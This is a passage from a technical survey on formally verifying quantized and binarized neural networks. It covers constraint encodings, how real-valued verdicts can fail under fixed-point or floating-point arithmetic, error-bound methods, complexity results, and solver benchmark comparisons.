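For d = 2, the sums from −2 to 1 round to 0, those from 2 to 5 round to 1, and those from 6 to 9 round to 2. The intervals meet without gaps or overlaps, so exactly one n fits each s. Rounding down has a simpler form, 2^d·n ≤ s < 2^d·n + 2^d. In network A this is 4t ≤ 3·x1 − 2·x2 ≤ 4t + 3, since < 4t + 4 and ≤ 4t + 3 are equivalent for integers.

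This form contains only sums and multiplications by constants. Its integers have no fixed width, so a failure cannot be hidden by declaring a variable too narrow. Downing and colleagues use the half-up version with an SMT solver for integer arithmetic. They preferred integer arithmetic to bit-vectors because they could then pass the constraints to programs that count integer solutions.

The capped ReLU is harder to express because it treats small, medium and large sums differently. Downing and colleagues handle these three cases separately. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) encodes all three in a single set of linear constraints. Each neuron has one 0-or-1 variable for every value it can output, and exactly one of these variables is 1. Two further inequalities ensure that it is the variable for the value to which the weighted sum rounds.

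QVIP rounds to the nearest integer, but the same construction works for network A, which rounds down. Its weighted sum lies between −8 and 12, so h can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3. With a variable v_k for each value k, the neuron becomes

v_0 + v_1 + v_2 + v_3 = 1

h = v_1 + 2·v_2 + 3·v_3

4h − M·v_0 ≤ 3·x1 − 2·x2 ≤ 4h + 3.

M is a large constant, and 8 is large enough here. If v_0 is 1, the lower limit drops to −8, so every negative sum gives h = 0, as the ReLU requires. The input limits and the negated property h ≥ 2 complete the query. The earlier counterexample, x1 = 4 and x2 = 0, solves it with v_3 = 1.

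Zhang and colleagues' encoding uses at most four constraints per neuron, whatever the number of bits, but the number of variables doubles with each additional bit. A 6-bit neuron has 64 possible values, and a 10-bit neuron has 1,024. Interval analysis reduces the number of variables. In the paper's example, a 6-bit neuron can only produce values from 0 to 8 within the perturbation region, so 9 variables suffice. A larger region widens the neurons' intervals, so the reduction is smaller.

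Mistry, Saha and Biswas (2022), in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, use mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which allows real variables alongside integer ones. They divide the sum by 2^F, keep the possibly fractional result η as a real number, and require an integer ζ with

η − offset ≤ ζ ≤ η.

If the offset is at least 1 − 2^(−F) and less than 1, the only integer that fits is η rounded down. For example, shifting 55 right by two bits gives η = 13.75. An offset of 0.75 allows values from 13 to 13.75, so ζ must be 13. With an offset of 0.7, no integer would fit and the constraints would have no solution. The verifier would then report that no counterexample exists, so an offset that is too small could cause a false property to be reported as proven.

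An offset too close to 1 is also risky because MILP solvers compute in floating point and tolerate tiny violations of a constraint, by default up to one millionth in Gurobi, the solver that both teams use. Mistry and colleagues recommend an offset of 1 − 2^(−2B) for B-bit numbers. With 10 bits, this leaves a margin of 2^(−20), slightly less than one millionth, so the solver could accept an integer that is one too low. The smallest permitted offset leaves a much wider margin.

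Mistry and colleagues handle overflow only by saturation, because MILP solvers have no built-in wrap-around. One could encode wrap-around by adding an integer q for each sum, writing s = r + 2^m·q and limiting r to the range of an m-bit number, but the solver would then have to search over q as well. Their examples clip 8-bit values at −256 and 255, although their formula gives the correct limits, −128 and 127. Their method does not cover sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent, but it allows each neuron its own number of fractional bits.

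Both teams report shorter running times than with the bit-vector methods they tested. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the many if-then-else terms and the binary representation of numbers slow down the SMT solvers.

### One-bit networks

In a binarized network, weights and neuron values are −1 or +1. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) gave the first exact translation of a deep network into Boolean logic. Each hidden neuron in the paper's networks computes a weighted sum and adds a bias b to get y. Batch normalization then rescales y to α(y − μ)/σ + γ, using constants from training. The neuron outputs +1 if the rescaled value is at least zero, and −1 otherwise.

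These constants are real numbers, but they all end up in one integer. If α and σ are positive, the neuron outputs +1 exactly when its weighted sum is at least C = μ − b − σγ/α. Each product in that sum is +1 where input and weight agree and −1 where they differ. With m agreements among n inputs, the sum is m − (n − m) = 2m − n. The condition for an output of +1 is therefore

m ≥ (C + n)/2.

Since m is an integer, we can round the right-hand side up to an integer threshold D. The neuron's output then depends only on whether at least D bits agree. A negative α reverses the inequality.

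Narodytska and colleagues give an example with weights 1 and −1, b = −0.5, α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. Then C is about −1.27, so m must be at least 0.37 and one agreement is enough. If +1 means true and −1 means false, the neuron computes "x1 or not x2". Comparing the scores of two classes also reduces to a count, over the inputs that the two classes weight differently. At the input layer, the count is weighted for 8-bit gray values because their bits stand for different powers of two.

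A SAT solver needs these counts as clauses. Narodytska and colleagues use a sequential counter, with helper variables r(i, j) that are true when at least j of the first i bits agree. The variable r(i, j) is true if r(i−1, j) is true, or if bit i agrees and r(i−1, j−1) is true. The neuron's output is r(n, D). A neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 needs up to 5,000 helper variables. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) instead uses cardinality networks, circuits that sort the bits so that the D-th sorted bit is the neuron's output.

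The solver can also do the counting itself. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) introduces MiniSatCS, a SAT solver with a built-in constraint that makes an output true exactly when at least D of n bits are true. The solver sets the output to true once D bits are true, or to false once more than n − D bits are false. For integer solvers, the same constraint can be written as m ≥ D·y and m ≤ D − 1 + (n − D + 1)·y, where m is the number of true bits and y is 1 if the output is true and 0 otherwise.

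Networks that mix binarized and ordinary layers are harder to encode in Boolean logic. In *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020) built the first verifier for them by extending Marabou, an SMT-based tool for real-valued networks. Marabou first looks for values that satisfy all the linear constraints, then corrects those that violate the activation functions. The extension adds support for the sign function, which returns +1 for zero and positive numbers and −1 for negative ones.

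One of their examples computes u = 0.5·(x1 − x2 + 1), g = sign(u) and an output of 2g. The query is whether the output can be at most 5 with x1 between 1 and 2 and x2 between −1 and 1. The solver starts with x1 = 1, x2 = 0, u = 1, g = −1 and an output of −2. Since sign(1) is 1, the solver changes g to 1. The output no longer equals 2g, so the solver changes it to 2, and all the constraints hold.

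If these repairs fail, the solver splits the problem into one case with u ≥ 0 and g = 1 and another with u < 0 and g = −1. Because k sign neurons can produce 2^k combinations, the tool first computes bounds on u to try to rule out cases. It also merges each batch normalization with the weighted sum before it, which is possible because real arithmetic does not round between the two steps.

In practice, the solver replaces u < 0 with u ≤ −ε for a small positive ε. Gurobi, which Zhang and colleagues use, does not accept strict inequalities either, but their scaled sums are multiples of a known step, such as 1/16, so any ε smaller than that step is safe. Real-valued layers have no such step, so Amir and colleagues guarantee correct answers only if ε is small enough, because the search skips every input for which u lies between −ε and 0.

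## Why a verdict holds only for the arithmetic that was encoded

The same trained weights can run in several kinds of arithmetic. Developers usually train them in 32-bit floating point, many verifiers treat them as exact real numbers, and the chip may compute with 8-bit integers. An interpretation of a network fixes which numbers its values can be and how each operation rounds and overflows. Every interpretation turns the weights into a different function from inputs to outputs. Write f_R for the function in exact real arithmetic and f_Q for the one that the fixed-point chip computes. A bit-vector formula describes f_Q, while a tool such as Reluplex reasons about f_R. A proof of

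for every input x: φ(x) ⇒ ψ(f_R(x))

establishes nothing about f_Q unless someone also shows how far the two functions can differ.

### A network that loses its robustness and regains it

A property can hold at low and at high precision and still fail in between. Giacobbe and colleagues show this with a network of one input, four hidden neurons and two outputs. All its weights and biases are multiples of 1/2, so one fractional bit stores them exactly. The versions with one, two and three fractional bits differ only in how they round the sums.

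The bottom output repeats the input. The top output is a constant, which the four hidden neurons compute one after the other, cutting off whatever the fractional bits cannot hold:

| Step | 1 fractional bit | 2 fractional bits | 3 fractional bits | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Multiply by 3/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Subtract from 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
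| Multiply by 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Multiply by 8 (top output) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

With one fractional bit, the network rounds 3/4 down to 1/2. The next neuron subtracts this value from 1, so its result is too large, and the top output is 4 instead of 3. A second bit removes that error, but now 3/8 can't be represented and becomes 1/4, which lowers the output to 2. With three bits, every step is exact.

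Suppose the input is 3/2, the top output stands for the correct class, and ε is 1. The allowed inputs then run from 1/2 to 5/2, and the network misclassifies any allowed input that is larger than the top output. It misclassifies none of them with one bit, three bits or exact arithmetic, but with two bits it misclassifies two, 9/4 and 5/2. A verifier for real-valued networks would therefore correctly prove f_R robust, even though the two-bit chip would still be open to attack.

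The example also works in the other direction. Take the input 9/2 with ε = 2, and let the bottom output be the correct class. The smallest allowed input is 5/2, so only the two-bit network, whose top output is 2, is robust. The one-bit and three-bit networks both fail, but not on all the same inputs. At 7/2, for example, only the one-bit network picks the wrong class.

Rounding to the nearest value instead of truncating does not make the error shrink steadily as bits are added either. The number 5/16 becomes 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three. Giacobbe and colleagues saw such reversals in their digit classifier too, where some images were robust at 7 bits but open to attack at 9 and 10.

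### The rounding rule on its own

Two chips can use the same weights and the same number of bits and still need different verdicts. Network A from the earlier sections computes h = clamp(⌊(3·x1 − 2·x2)/4⌋, 0, 7) for 25 inputs, and the property is h ≤ 1. Changing only how the network rounds after dividing by 4 gives:

| Rounding | Weighted sums that break h ≤ 1 | Failing inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Down | 8 or more | 4 of 25 |
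| To nearest, halves down | 7 or more | 5 of 25 |
| To nearest, halves up | 6 or more | 7 of 25 |
| None (exact arithmetic) | 5 or more | 8 of 25 |

A solver would return "satisfiable" in all four cases, but its counterexample might be useless. The input x1 = 2, x2 = 0 has a weighted sum of 6, so it violates the property in exact arithmetic but satisfies it on a chip that rounds down.

The verdict itself depends on the arithmetic if the property instead limits x1 to the range 0 to 3 and requires h ≤ 2. In exact arithmetic, the property fails only at (3, 0), where h = 9/4 = 2.25. The quantized network turns 2.25 into 2, whether it rounds down or to the nearest integer, so it has no failures.

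A property can also hold in exact arithmetic but fail on the chip. If x1 is limited to the range 0 to 2, the largest weighted sum is 6, which stands for 0.375 in exact arithmetic. This satisfies a requirement that the actual output be at most 0.4. A chip that rounds halves up turns 6/4 = 1.5 into 2, which stands for an output of 0.5 and breaks the requirement.

The choice between an arithmetic shift and rounding towards zero also matters for negative sums. Shifting −3 right by one bit gives −2, while integer division by 2 in C gives −1. The clamp removes this difference in network A, but with a bias of 1 the two rules would give different results for 4 of the 25 inputs, those with sums of −1, −2 or −3.

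Rounding the inputs can matter just as much. Sena and colleagues give a small network that computes

f = ReLU(2·x1 − 3·x2) + ReLU(x1 + 4·x2),

and require f ≥ 2.7 at x1 = 0.749 and x2 = 0.498. In exact arithmetic f is 2.745. With six fractional bits they get about 2.69, and the property fails. Their result follows if the network rounds the inputs down, to 47/64 and 31/64, which makes f = 172/64. If it rounds them to the nearest multiple of 1/64 instead, f is 2.75 and the property holds. A seventh fractional bit also rescues it, since f is then about 2.72 even with the inputs rounded down.

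The number format must also be able to represent the limit in the property. Six fractional bits cannot store 2.7 exactly, because it equals 172.8/64. If a conversion rounded it down to 172/64, the failing output of 172/64 would become acceptable, and the verifier would report the property as proven. Sena and colleagues warn about such constants in a footnote.

### How often the real-valued verdict was wrong

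Small examples show that verdicts can differ. Giacobbe and colleagues measured how often this happens in their trained classifier for handwritten digits. They ran Reluplex on the real-valued network and compared its verdicts with the exact ones for the five quantized versions. They also tested IFGSM (the iterative fast gradient sign method), an attack that repeatedly shifts every pixel by a small step in the direction that makes a misclassification more likely.

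The comparison covers only the 244 test images that every method finished in time, so the hardest cases are missing. The paper reports percentages, and the counts below are the whole numbers that match them:

| Bits | Robust in real arithmetic only | Robust when quantized only | Wrong real-valued verdicts | Real-valued attacks that failed on the quantized network | Vulnerable images where IFGSM found no attack |
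|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 61 | 8 | 28.3% | 1 of 13 | 3 of 74 |
| 7 | 16 | 4 | 8.2% | 1 of 17 | 4 of 33 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 3.3% | 2 of 20 | 2 of 27 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.8% | 4 of 20 | 2 of 21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.8% | 4 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The 6-bit row looks worse than it is. The 6-bit network misclassifies 65 of the 244 unmodified images, and the published accuracies suggest that the comparison counts such images as vulnerable. If so, at least 52 of the 61 images in the first column were misclassified without an attack, and an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed the problem. Such a test would have helped less at 7 bits, where the network classifies about 92 percent of the images correctly but the real-valued verdict was still wrong for 20 of them.

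At 9 and 10 bits, the real-valued verdict was wrong for two images, one in each direction. That is accurate enough for an estimate but not for a proof, because Reluplex's answer doesn't show which verdicts are wrong.

At 10 bits, the real-valued and quantized networks almost always agree on whether an attack exists, but 20 percent of the attacks on the real-valued network failed on the quantized one. Giacobbe and colleagues conclude that attacks have to be more precisely targeted as precision rises. With only 20 images, though, the increase from 1 or 2 failed attacks to 4 is weak evidence for a trend. A user can quickly check whether an attack still works by running the quantized network on it, but no such quick test exists for a proof of robustness.

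IFGSM attacks the quantized network itself, so it has no mismatch in arithmetic, but at 7 bits it still missed 4 of 33 vulnerable images, probably because rounding makes the output change in steps while the attack relies on gradients. Up to 8 bits, it made fewer errors than the real-valued verdicts, so someone with a coarsely quantized network and no exact verifier would have learned more from the attack.

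### The same mismatch in floating point

This problem also occurs in ordinary floating-point networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked networks that had been verified as robust by MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just prove its classification robust, used the verifier to find the input in the region closest to being misclassified, and added tiny random changes to that input until rounding errors changed the classification.

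Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same network, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Thirty-two of these successes came from one implementation, a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors. They list quantization as one remedy, because integer arithmetic lets the verifier and the chip compute exactly the same thing.

The order of operations can also affect whether a verdict holds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the floating-point operations used to run them and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. A fixed-point network whose sums cannot overflow cannot detect the order this way, because its sums are the same in any order.

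Verifiers of floating-point code can also give wrong verdicts if they lack the right model of the mathematical functions the code calls. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the model checker CBMC wrongly reported a violation in 121 of 912 tasks when it had no such model. The number fell to 25 with models based on one function library and to 69 with models based on another.

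How much the mismatch matters depends on its size. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. On three normally trained image classifiers in 32-bit floating point, he found false certificates only for perturbations between about 4·10^−8 and 2·10^−6, far too small to matter in practice. With 16-bit floating point, they occurred for perturbations between 4·10^−4 and 9·10^−3. For the 32-bit networks, his search of 8-bit images found no false certificate at the perturbation sizes people normally test.

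Then he altered the digit classifier's weights, adding a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent. But the huge intermediate values magnified the rounding errors about a million times, and 24 of the 9,549 certified test images now had a misclassified neighbor within the standard distance. The certifier could not distinguish the altered network from the original because it did not account for rounding.

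### Carrying a verdict over with an error bound

There is a good reply to all these counterexamples. If the real-valued network is robust by a comfortable margin, small errors cannot change its classification, so a bound on the errors is enough to carry the verdict over. Suppose that no output of f_Q differs from the same output of f_R by δ or more, anywhere in the perturbation region. Suppose also that in f_R the correct class c beats every rival j by at least 2δ. Then

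f_Q(x)_c > f_R(x)_c − δ ≥ f_R(x)_j + δ > f_Q(x)_j,

and the quantized network picks c as well. Murray builds his floating-point certifier on this idea. The usual check requires the margin at the original input to exceed L·ε, where L limits how fast the margin can change with distance. His check requires it to exceed L·ε plus a bound on the rounding errors throughout the region.

In Network A, rounding to the nearest integer moves the actual output by at most 0.125. With the limit of 0.4, the exact output reached 0.375, which left a margin of 0.025. That margin was too small, and rounding broke the property. With a limit of 0.5, the margin would have been 0.125, and the verdict for exact arithmetic would also have held with rounding.

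For larger networks, a tool has to compute the bound. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) introduced a method for networks whose weights and neuron values are both quantized. Given an input region and a number ε, it checks whether the quantized network's output for the predicted class stays within ε of the real-valued network's output for every input in the region. Here ε limits the error, not the perturbation.

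One could compute the output range of each network and subtract the ranges, but this gives poor bounds. If both outputs lie between 3 and 6, subtraction allows an error of up to 3 even if the two outputs never differ by more than 0.1. QEBVerif instead follows the difference itself through the layers. For a weight w that quantization turns into w′, and a neuron value x that it turns into x′,

w′x′ − wx = w′(x′ − x) + (w′ − w)x.

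The difference after a layer therefore comes from the difference before it and from rounding the weights, the bias, and the sum. Rounding the sum adds at most half a step. In the paper's small example, a weight of 1.2 is rounded to 1.25, which contributes 0.02 to 0.04 to the difference for inputs between 0.4 and 0.8. Rounding the neuron's sum to two fractional bits contributes up to 0.125 in either direction. After two layers, the tool bounds the error between −0.245 and 0.118.

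If these bounds do not prove the property, QEBVerif encodes both networks as one mixed-integer linear program and searches for an input whose error reaches ε. The method is therefore complete, given enough time and ignoring the solver's floating-point tolerance.

Zhang, Song and Sun tested it on 2,700 tasks with digit classifiers and ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. The quick bounds alone proved 60 percent of the tasks. The full method settled 89 percent within an hour each. These rates depend on the error bounds the team chose to test, which ranged from 1 to 8 for the digit classifiers.

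How many tasks the quick bounds can prove depends heavily on network size and precision. At 8 bits, the bounds proved 136 of 150 tasks for a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, but only 27 of 150 for one with four hidden layers of 1,024. At 4 bits, they proved one task for the larger network.

QEBVerif's results are not yet enough to transfer a classification verdict from the real-valued network to the quantized one, because the experiments bound only the output for the predicted class, and the argument above also needs a bound for every rival class. A program that contains both networks can also easily be harder to solve than one that contains only the quantized network, which a user could check directly. The approach therefore saves work mainly when the quick bounds suffice or when somebody already has a large-margin proof for the real-valued network.

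Tighter quick bounds would make it more useful. In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) compute them with zonotopes, shapes that record how values depend on each other. Suppose one neuron's value is 3 + e and another's is 3 − e, with e anywhere between −1 and 1. Adding the two neurons' ranges puts their sum between 4 and 8, while a zonotope keeps track of e, which cancels, and gives exactly 6.

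Rounding and clamping do not fit this linear form, so the method encloses both operations together in a strip around a straight line. Each neuron that needs a strip adds one unknown like e. A more precise version, the constrained zonotope, also excludes impossible values, such as outputs below zero or above the cap, and computes the final bounds by linear programming.

The team compared both versions with the quick stage of QEBVerif on ten ACAS Xu networks, at 6, 8 and 10 bits. The radius is the largest allowed change to an input, in steps of 1/256. The average widths of the error bounds were:

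| Radius | Plain zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, quick stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

At the two smallest radii, constrained zonotopes gave bounds about 70 to 85 percent narrower than QEBVerif's and took 65 to 80 percent less time. From radius 13 on, QEBVerif's bounds were narrower. Plain zonotopes took about 2 milliseconds on average, nearly 300 times faster than QEBVerif. All the regions surround a single input point, and the comparison leaves out QEBVerif's slower, exact stage.

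Even the narrowest average in the table is wide for this purpose. Zhang, Song and Sun tried to prove error bounds of 0.05 to 0.4 on ACAS Xu, which correspond to widths of at most 0.8. At larger radii, the zonotope bounds also depend little on quantization. Debbas and colleagues report that at radius 19 the bounds changed by less than 0.3 percent between 6 and 10 bits, although the networks' rounding steps differ by a factor of 16. The method encloses each network's outputs separately and subtracts at the end, so on a large region its bounds mostly reflect how loose those enclosures are.

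## How hard the question is, and how large a network has been checked

When error bounds are too loose for a verdict on the real-valued network to apply to the quantized one, the verifier has to check the quantized network directly, which can take impractically long. Complexity theory describes the worst case, and experiments show which networks existing tools can handle.

### Why finding one failing input is hard

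Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the length of its description. The work is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. For Boolean satisfiability, the certificate is a satisfying assignment, which can be very hard to find but is quick to check.

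A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes all of NP, because a program can try one certificate after another in the same memory. Most complexity theorists expect PSPACE to be larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

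When a verifier looks for an input that breaks a property, the certificate is the counterexample, since running the quantized network on it settles the matter. To see that the question is also NP-hard, take a Boolean formula in clauses of three and build a network from it. Let every input be 0 for false or 1 for true. The clause "p or q or not r" becomes

ReLU(S) − ReLU(S − 1), with S = p + q + (1 − r).

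This is 0 if S is 0 and 1 if S is 1, 2 or 3, so it is 1 exactly when the clause is true. With n clauses c_1 to c_n, the output neuron computes

ReLU(c_1 + … + c_n − (n − 1)),

which is 1 if all the clauses are true and 0 otherwise. The property "the output is 0 for every input" fails exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a fast verifier for all networks would also be a fast SAT solver.

In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) apply this construction, which comes from work on real-valued networks, to quantized ones. Its weights are so simple that a number format needs only enough bits to count the clauses. However, this kind of hardness concerns the worst case. Many properties of a trained classifier may be easy to decide, since it was not built to encode a logic problem.

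### The 2021 theorem

Henzinger and colleagues proved a stronger lower bound in a 2021 AAAI paper. They showed that verifying a quantized network is PSPACE-hard for properties whose output condition is a bit-vector formula with equality and the bitwise operations "and", "or" and "not", and with widths and constants written in binary. This holds even if the property allows every input. Deciding whether such a formula is satisfiable, without any network, is only NP-complete.

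This logic has no addition and no "less than", but an extra output neuron can supply both. The neuron computes a weighted sum of the other outputs and shifts it to the right until only the sign bit is left. The formula then tests whether the neuron's output is 0, so the logic can also express the usual properties, which compare outputs with each other or with a limit.

The proof translates quantified Boolean formulas into networks. These formulas put "for all" or "there exists" in front of each variable, and deciding whether one is true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. Take the formula

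for all a, for all b, there exists c: c is true exactly when a and b differ.

Here c may depend on a and b, so proving the formula true takes a table with one value of c for each of the four combinations. The translation stores the whole table in a single neuron value, with one bit per combination:

a = 0101

b = 0011

c = 0110

The network produces the fixed patterns for a and b, while the solver chooses c through an input. A bit-vector formula evaluates "c is true exactly when a and b differ" on all four combinations of a and b at once and tests whether every bit of the result is 1. Every bit is 1 when c = 0110, so the quantified formula is true.

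The order of the quantifiers matters too. In "for all a, there exists c, for all b", c may depend only on a. The network enforces this by repeating the first two bits of the input, so c can only be 0000, 0101, 1010 or 1111. None of these passes the test, so the formula is false.

With k variables under "for all", a neuron value needs 2^k bits. For k = 50, a single value would fill about 140 terabytes. The description of the network is still short because it states the bit width only as a number, and 2^50 has 51 binary digits. The description also omits the long bit patterns, because the network generates them by shifting and adding. Each step doubles the number of copies of a block, so no variable needs more than 2k + 4 neurons.

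Henzinger and colleagues concluded that verifying quantized networks is harder than verifying real-valued ones, which is NP-complete for properties written as linear inequalities. They thought this partly explained why tools for quantized networks could handle only smaller networks. They also pointed out that their logic can express more than the usual properties require.

### Where the extra hardness comes from

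In May 2026, Alsmann and colleagues showed that the conclusion does not hold for a network already quantized to a given format. The description of such a network includes every bit of each weight, so an 8-bit weight takes up eight bits. The width therefore cannot be exponentially larger than the description, and a counterexample is short enough to check in polynomial time. The question is NP-complete, whether the specification consists of linear inequalities or bit-vector formulas. The 2021 construction does not work here because even a weight of 1 would take up 2^k bits.

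Verification is PSPACE-hard when the verifier is given a network with exact fractions as weights and, separately, a number format in which to run it. Because the format's width is written in binary, it can be exponentially larger than the rest of the description. This case arises when someone downloads a trained network and picks the format afterwards, although in practice the width will be something like 8 or 16.

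The results for all the settings are:

| What the verifier receives | Linear specifications | Bit-vector specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Network in exact arithmetic | NP-complete | not considered |
| Network already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights plus a fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights plus a floating-point format, exponent width constant | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
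| Exact weights plus any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

NEXPTIME is like NP, except that certificates can be exponentially long. A linear specification is a list of inequalities that must all hold, so checking the robustness of a ten-class network takes nine separate queries, one for each rival class.

The complexity of verification rises from NP to PSPACE only when the specification uses bit-vectors and the bit width is given separately in binary. Quantization alone does not cause the increase, although many readers took the 2021 theorem to mean that it does. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase to the richer specification language, but their own results show that this is only half of the explanation, since the problem remains NP-complete with bit-vector specifications if the network is already quantized.

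The 2021 paper proved only that the problem is PSPACE-hard, so it was also a mistake to cite it as showing PSPACE-completeness. The matching upper bound for fixed-point formats came in 2026. Its proof uses an automaton that reads all the numbers one bit at a time, from right to left, and keeps only a small record of carries and rounding. In floating point, two numbers with different exponents must be aligned before they are added, and the automaton would have to store every bit in between. The general floating-point case is therefore still open.

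The NP result for linear specifications with a separate format depends on the assumption that quantizing the weights takes polynomial time. A weight of 1/3 in a format with 2^k fractional bits has 2^k binary digits, so the assumption rules out some combinations of weights and formats.

Deployed networks use numbers a few bits wide, so the PSPACE result has little bearing on them and does not explain why their verifiers lag behind those for real-valued networks. Henzinger and colleagues offer a more practical reason. Plain ReLU consists of two straight pieces, while its quantized version is a staircase with one step for each value the neuron can take. Linear programming works well on the two pieces but badly on the staircase. All these results concern whether a failing input exists. Counting the failing inputs is, as far as anyone knows, harder still.

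### Shrinking the bit-vector formula

Besides the theorem, Henzinger and colleagues developed three ways to simplify the bit-vector encoding of Giacobbe and colleagues. Two of them use the bounds that interval analysis gives on each neuron's value.

The limits can show that some branches of the capped ReLU are dead, meaning that no allowed input reaches them. In network A from the earlier sections, the weighted sum lies between −8 and 12, so the shifted value t lies between −2 and 3. It never reaches the cap of 7, and

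ite(t < 0, 0, ite(t ≥ 7, 7, t)) becomes ite(t < 0, 0, t).

In network B the sum lies between 0 and 20, so t lies between 0 and 5. Both tests are therefore unnecessary, and h equals t. Each test removed leaves the solver one fewer case distinction to explore. The cap also stops neurons' upper limits in the interval analysis from growing indefinitely from layer to layer.

The same limits show how wide each variable has to be. For a value between lb and ub, the formula needs

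1 + log2(max{|lb|, |ub|} + 1)

bits, rounded up. For network A's sum, that is five instead of nine.

The remaining technique reuses the results of multiplications. If a formula contains both 3·x and 6·x, 3·x can be computed once and shifted left by one bit to give 6·x. The algorithm sorts a neuron's outgoing weights by absolute value and checks whether each one equals an earlier weight, the negative of an earlier weight, or an earlier weight times a power of two. Such matches are common in quantized networks because few distinct weights are possible and each input has many outgoing weights. Ignoring sign and factors of two, nonzero 6-bit weights have only 16 different values, the odd numbers from 1 to 31, and in the digit classifiers of this literature each pixel typically feeds 64 neurons or more.

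### How much each technique helped

Henzinger and colleagues tested the techniques on a 6-bit digit classifier, which they describe as having 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs. They used about 100 correctly classified MNIST images for each of four radii, and the solver was again Boolector. The number of images solved was:

| ε | Images | Baseline, Lingeling | Baseline, CaDiCaL | All three techniques |
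|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 63 | 92 | 99 |
| 2 | 99 | 0 | 20 | 94 |
| 3 | 96 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| 4 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 54 |

The median time fell from 8,803 seconds for the original baseline to 5 seconds, a factor of about 1,760. Part of that speedup came from replacing Lingeling, the separate SAT solver that Boolector originally used, with CaDiCaL. That switch alone, with no change to the encoding, cut the baseline median to 2,798 seconds and raised the number of solved images from 63 to 115. The new encoding reduced the median by a further factor of 560. The paper's claim of a speedup of more than three orders of magnitude therefore includes the change of SAT solver.

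The medians also cover only the images that each method solved. The original baseline's median covers 63 images, all at ε = 1, while the 5-second median covers 318 images, 219 of which have a larger radius. The ratio of the medians is therefore not the speedup on any particular image, and it probably understates the gain on the hard ones. The new method's mean was 90 seconds, so some images took far longer than the median.

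On Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of clothing images, the new method solved 194 of 264 images in a median time of 4 seconds. The original baseline's median was 6,927 seconds, based on only two images.

To see which technique mattered, the team switched them off one at a time on MNIST:

| Setup | Images solved, of 391 | Total time on solved images |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 318 | 7.9 h |
| Without shared multiplications | 316 | 7.7 h |
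| Without minimal widths | 315 | 5.1 h |
| Without interval analysis | 107 | 126.0 h |
| Without activation simplification | 88 | 83.2 h |

Simplifying the activations accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The other two techniques added two or three solved images each. Without the simplification, they solved 88 images, fewer than the 115 that the unmodified baseline solved with the same SAT solver, so they may have done harm on their own. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that both techniques create extra dependencies between variables, which would hamper the quick local search that Boolector tries before it translates the formula into Boolean logic.

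It is also not certain which network these numbers describe. The paper's count of 52,650 parameters fits two hidden layers, but Zhang and colleagues, who used the published 6-bit MNIST network in their own experiments, list it with a single hidden layer of 64 neurons. They ran the same SMT tool on the same images, with a limit of two hours per image, and their success rates correspond to 99, 93, 70 and 53 solved images, almost exactly the published counts. On a network with two hidden layers that they trained themselves, the tool solved 42 percent of the images at ε = 1 and none at ε = 3. The published results are therefore probably for the network with one hidden layer.

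### Integer programming against bit-vectors

Zhang and colleagues ran these experiments to compare the SMT tool with QVIP, their own ILP verifier. Both had two hours per image and used a single thread. The percentages of images solved were:

| 6-bit network | Method | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-64-10 | SMT | 100 | 94 | 73 | 55 |
| | ILP | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
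| 784-100-10 | SMT | 84 | 22 | 4 | 0 |
| | ILP | 100 | 97 | 95 | 81 |
| 784-64-32-10 | SMT | 42 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| | ILP | 98 | 86 | 44 | 20 |
| 784-64-10, Fashion-MNIST | SMT | 87 | 81 | 60 | 41 |
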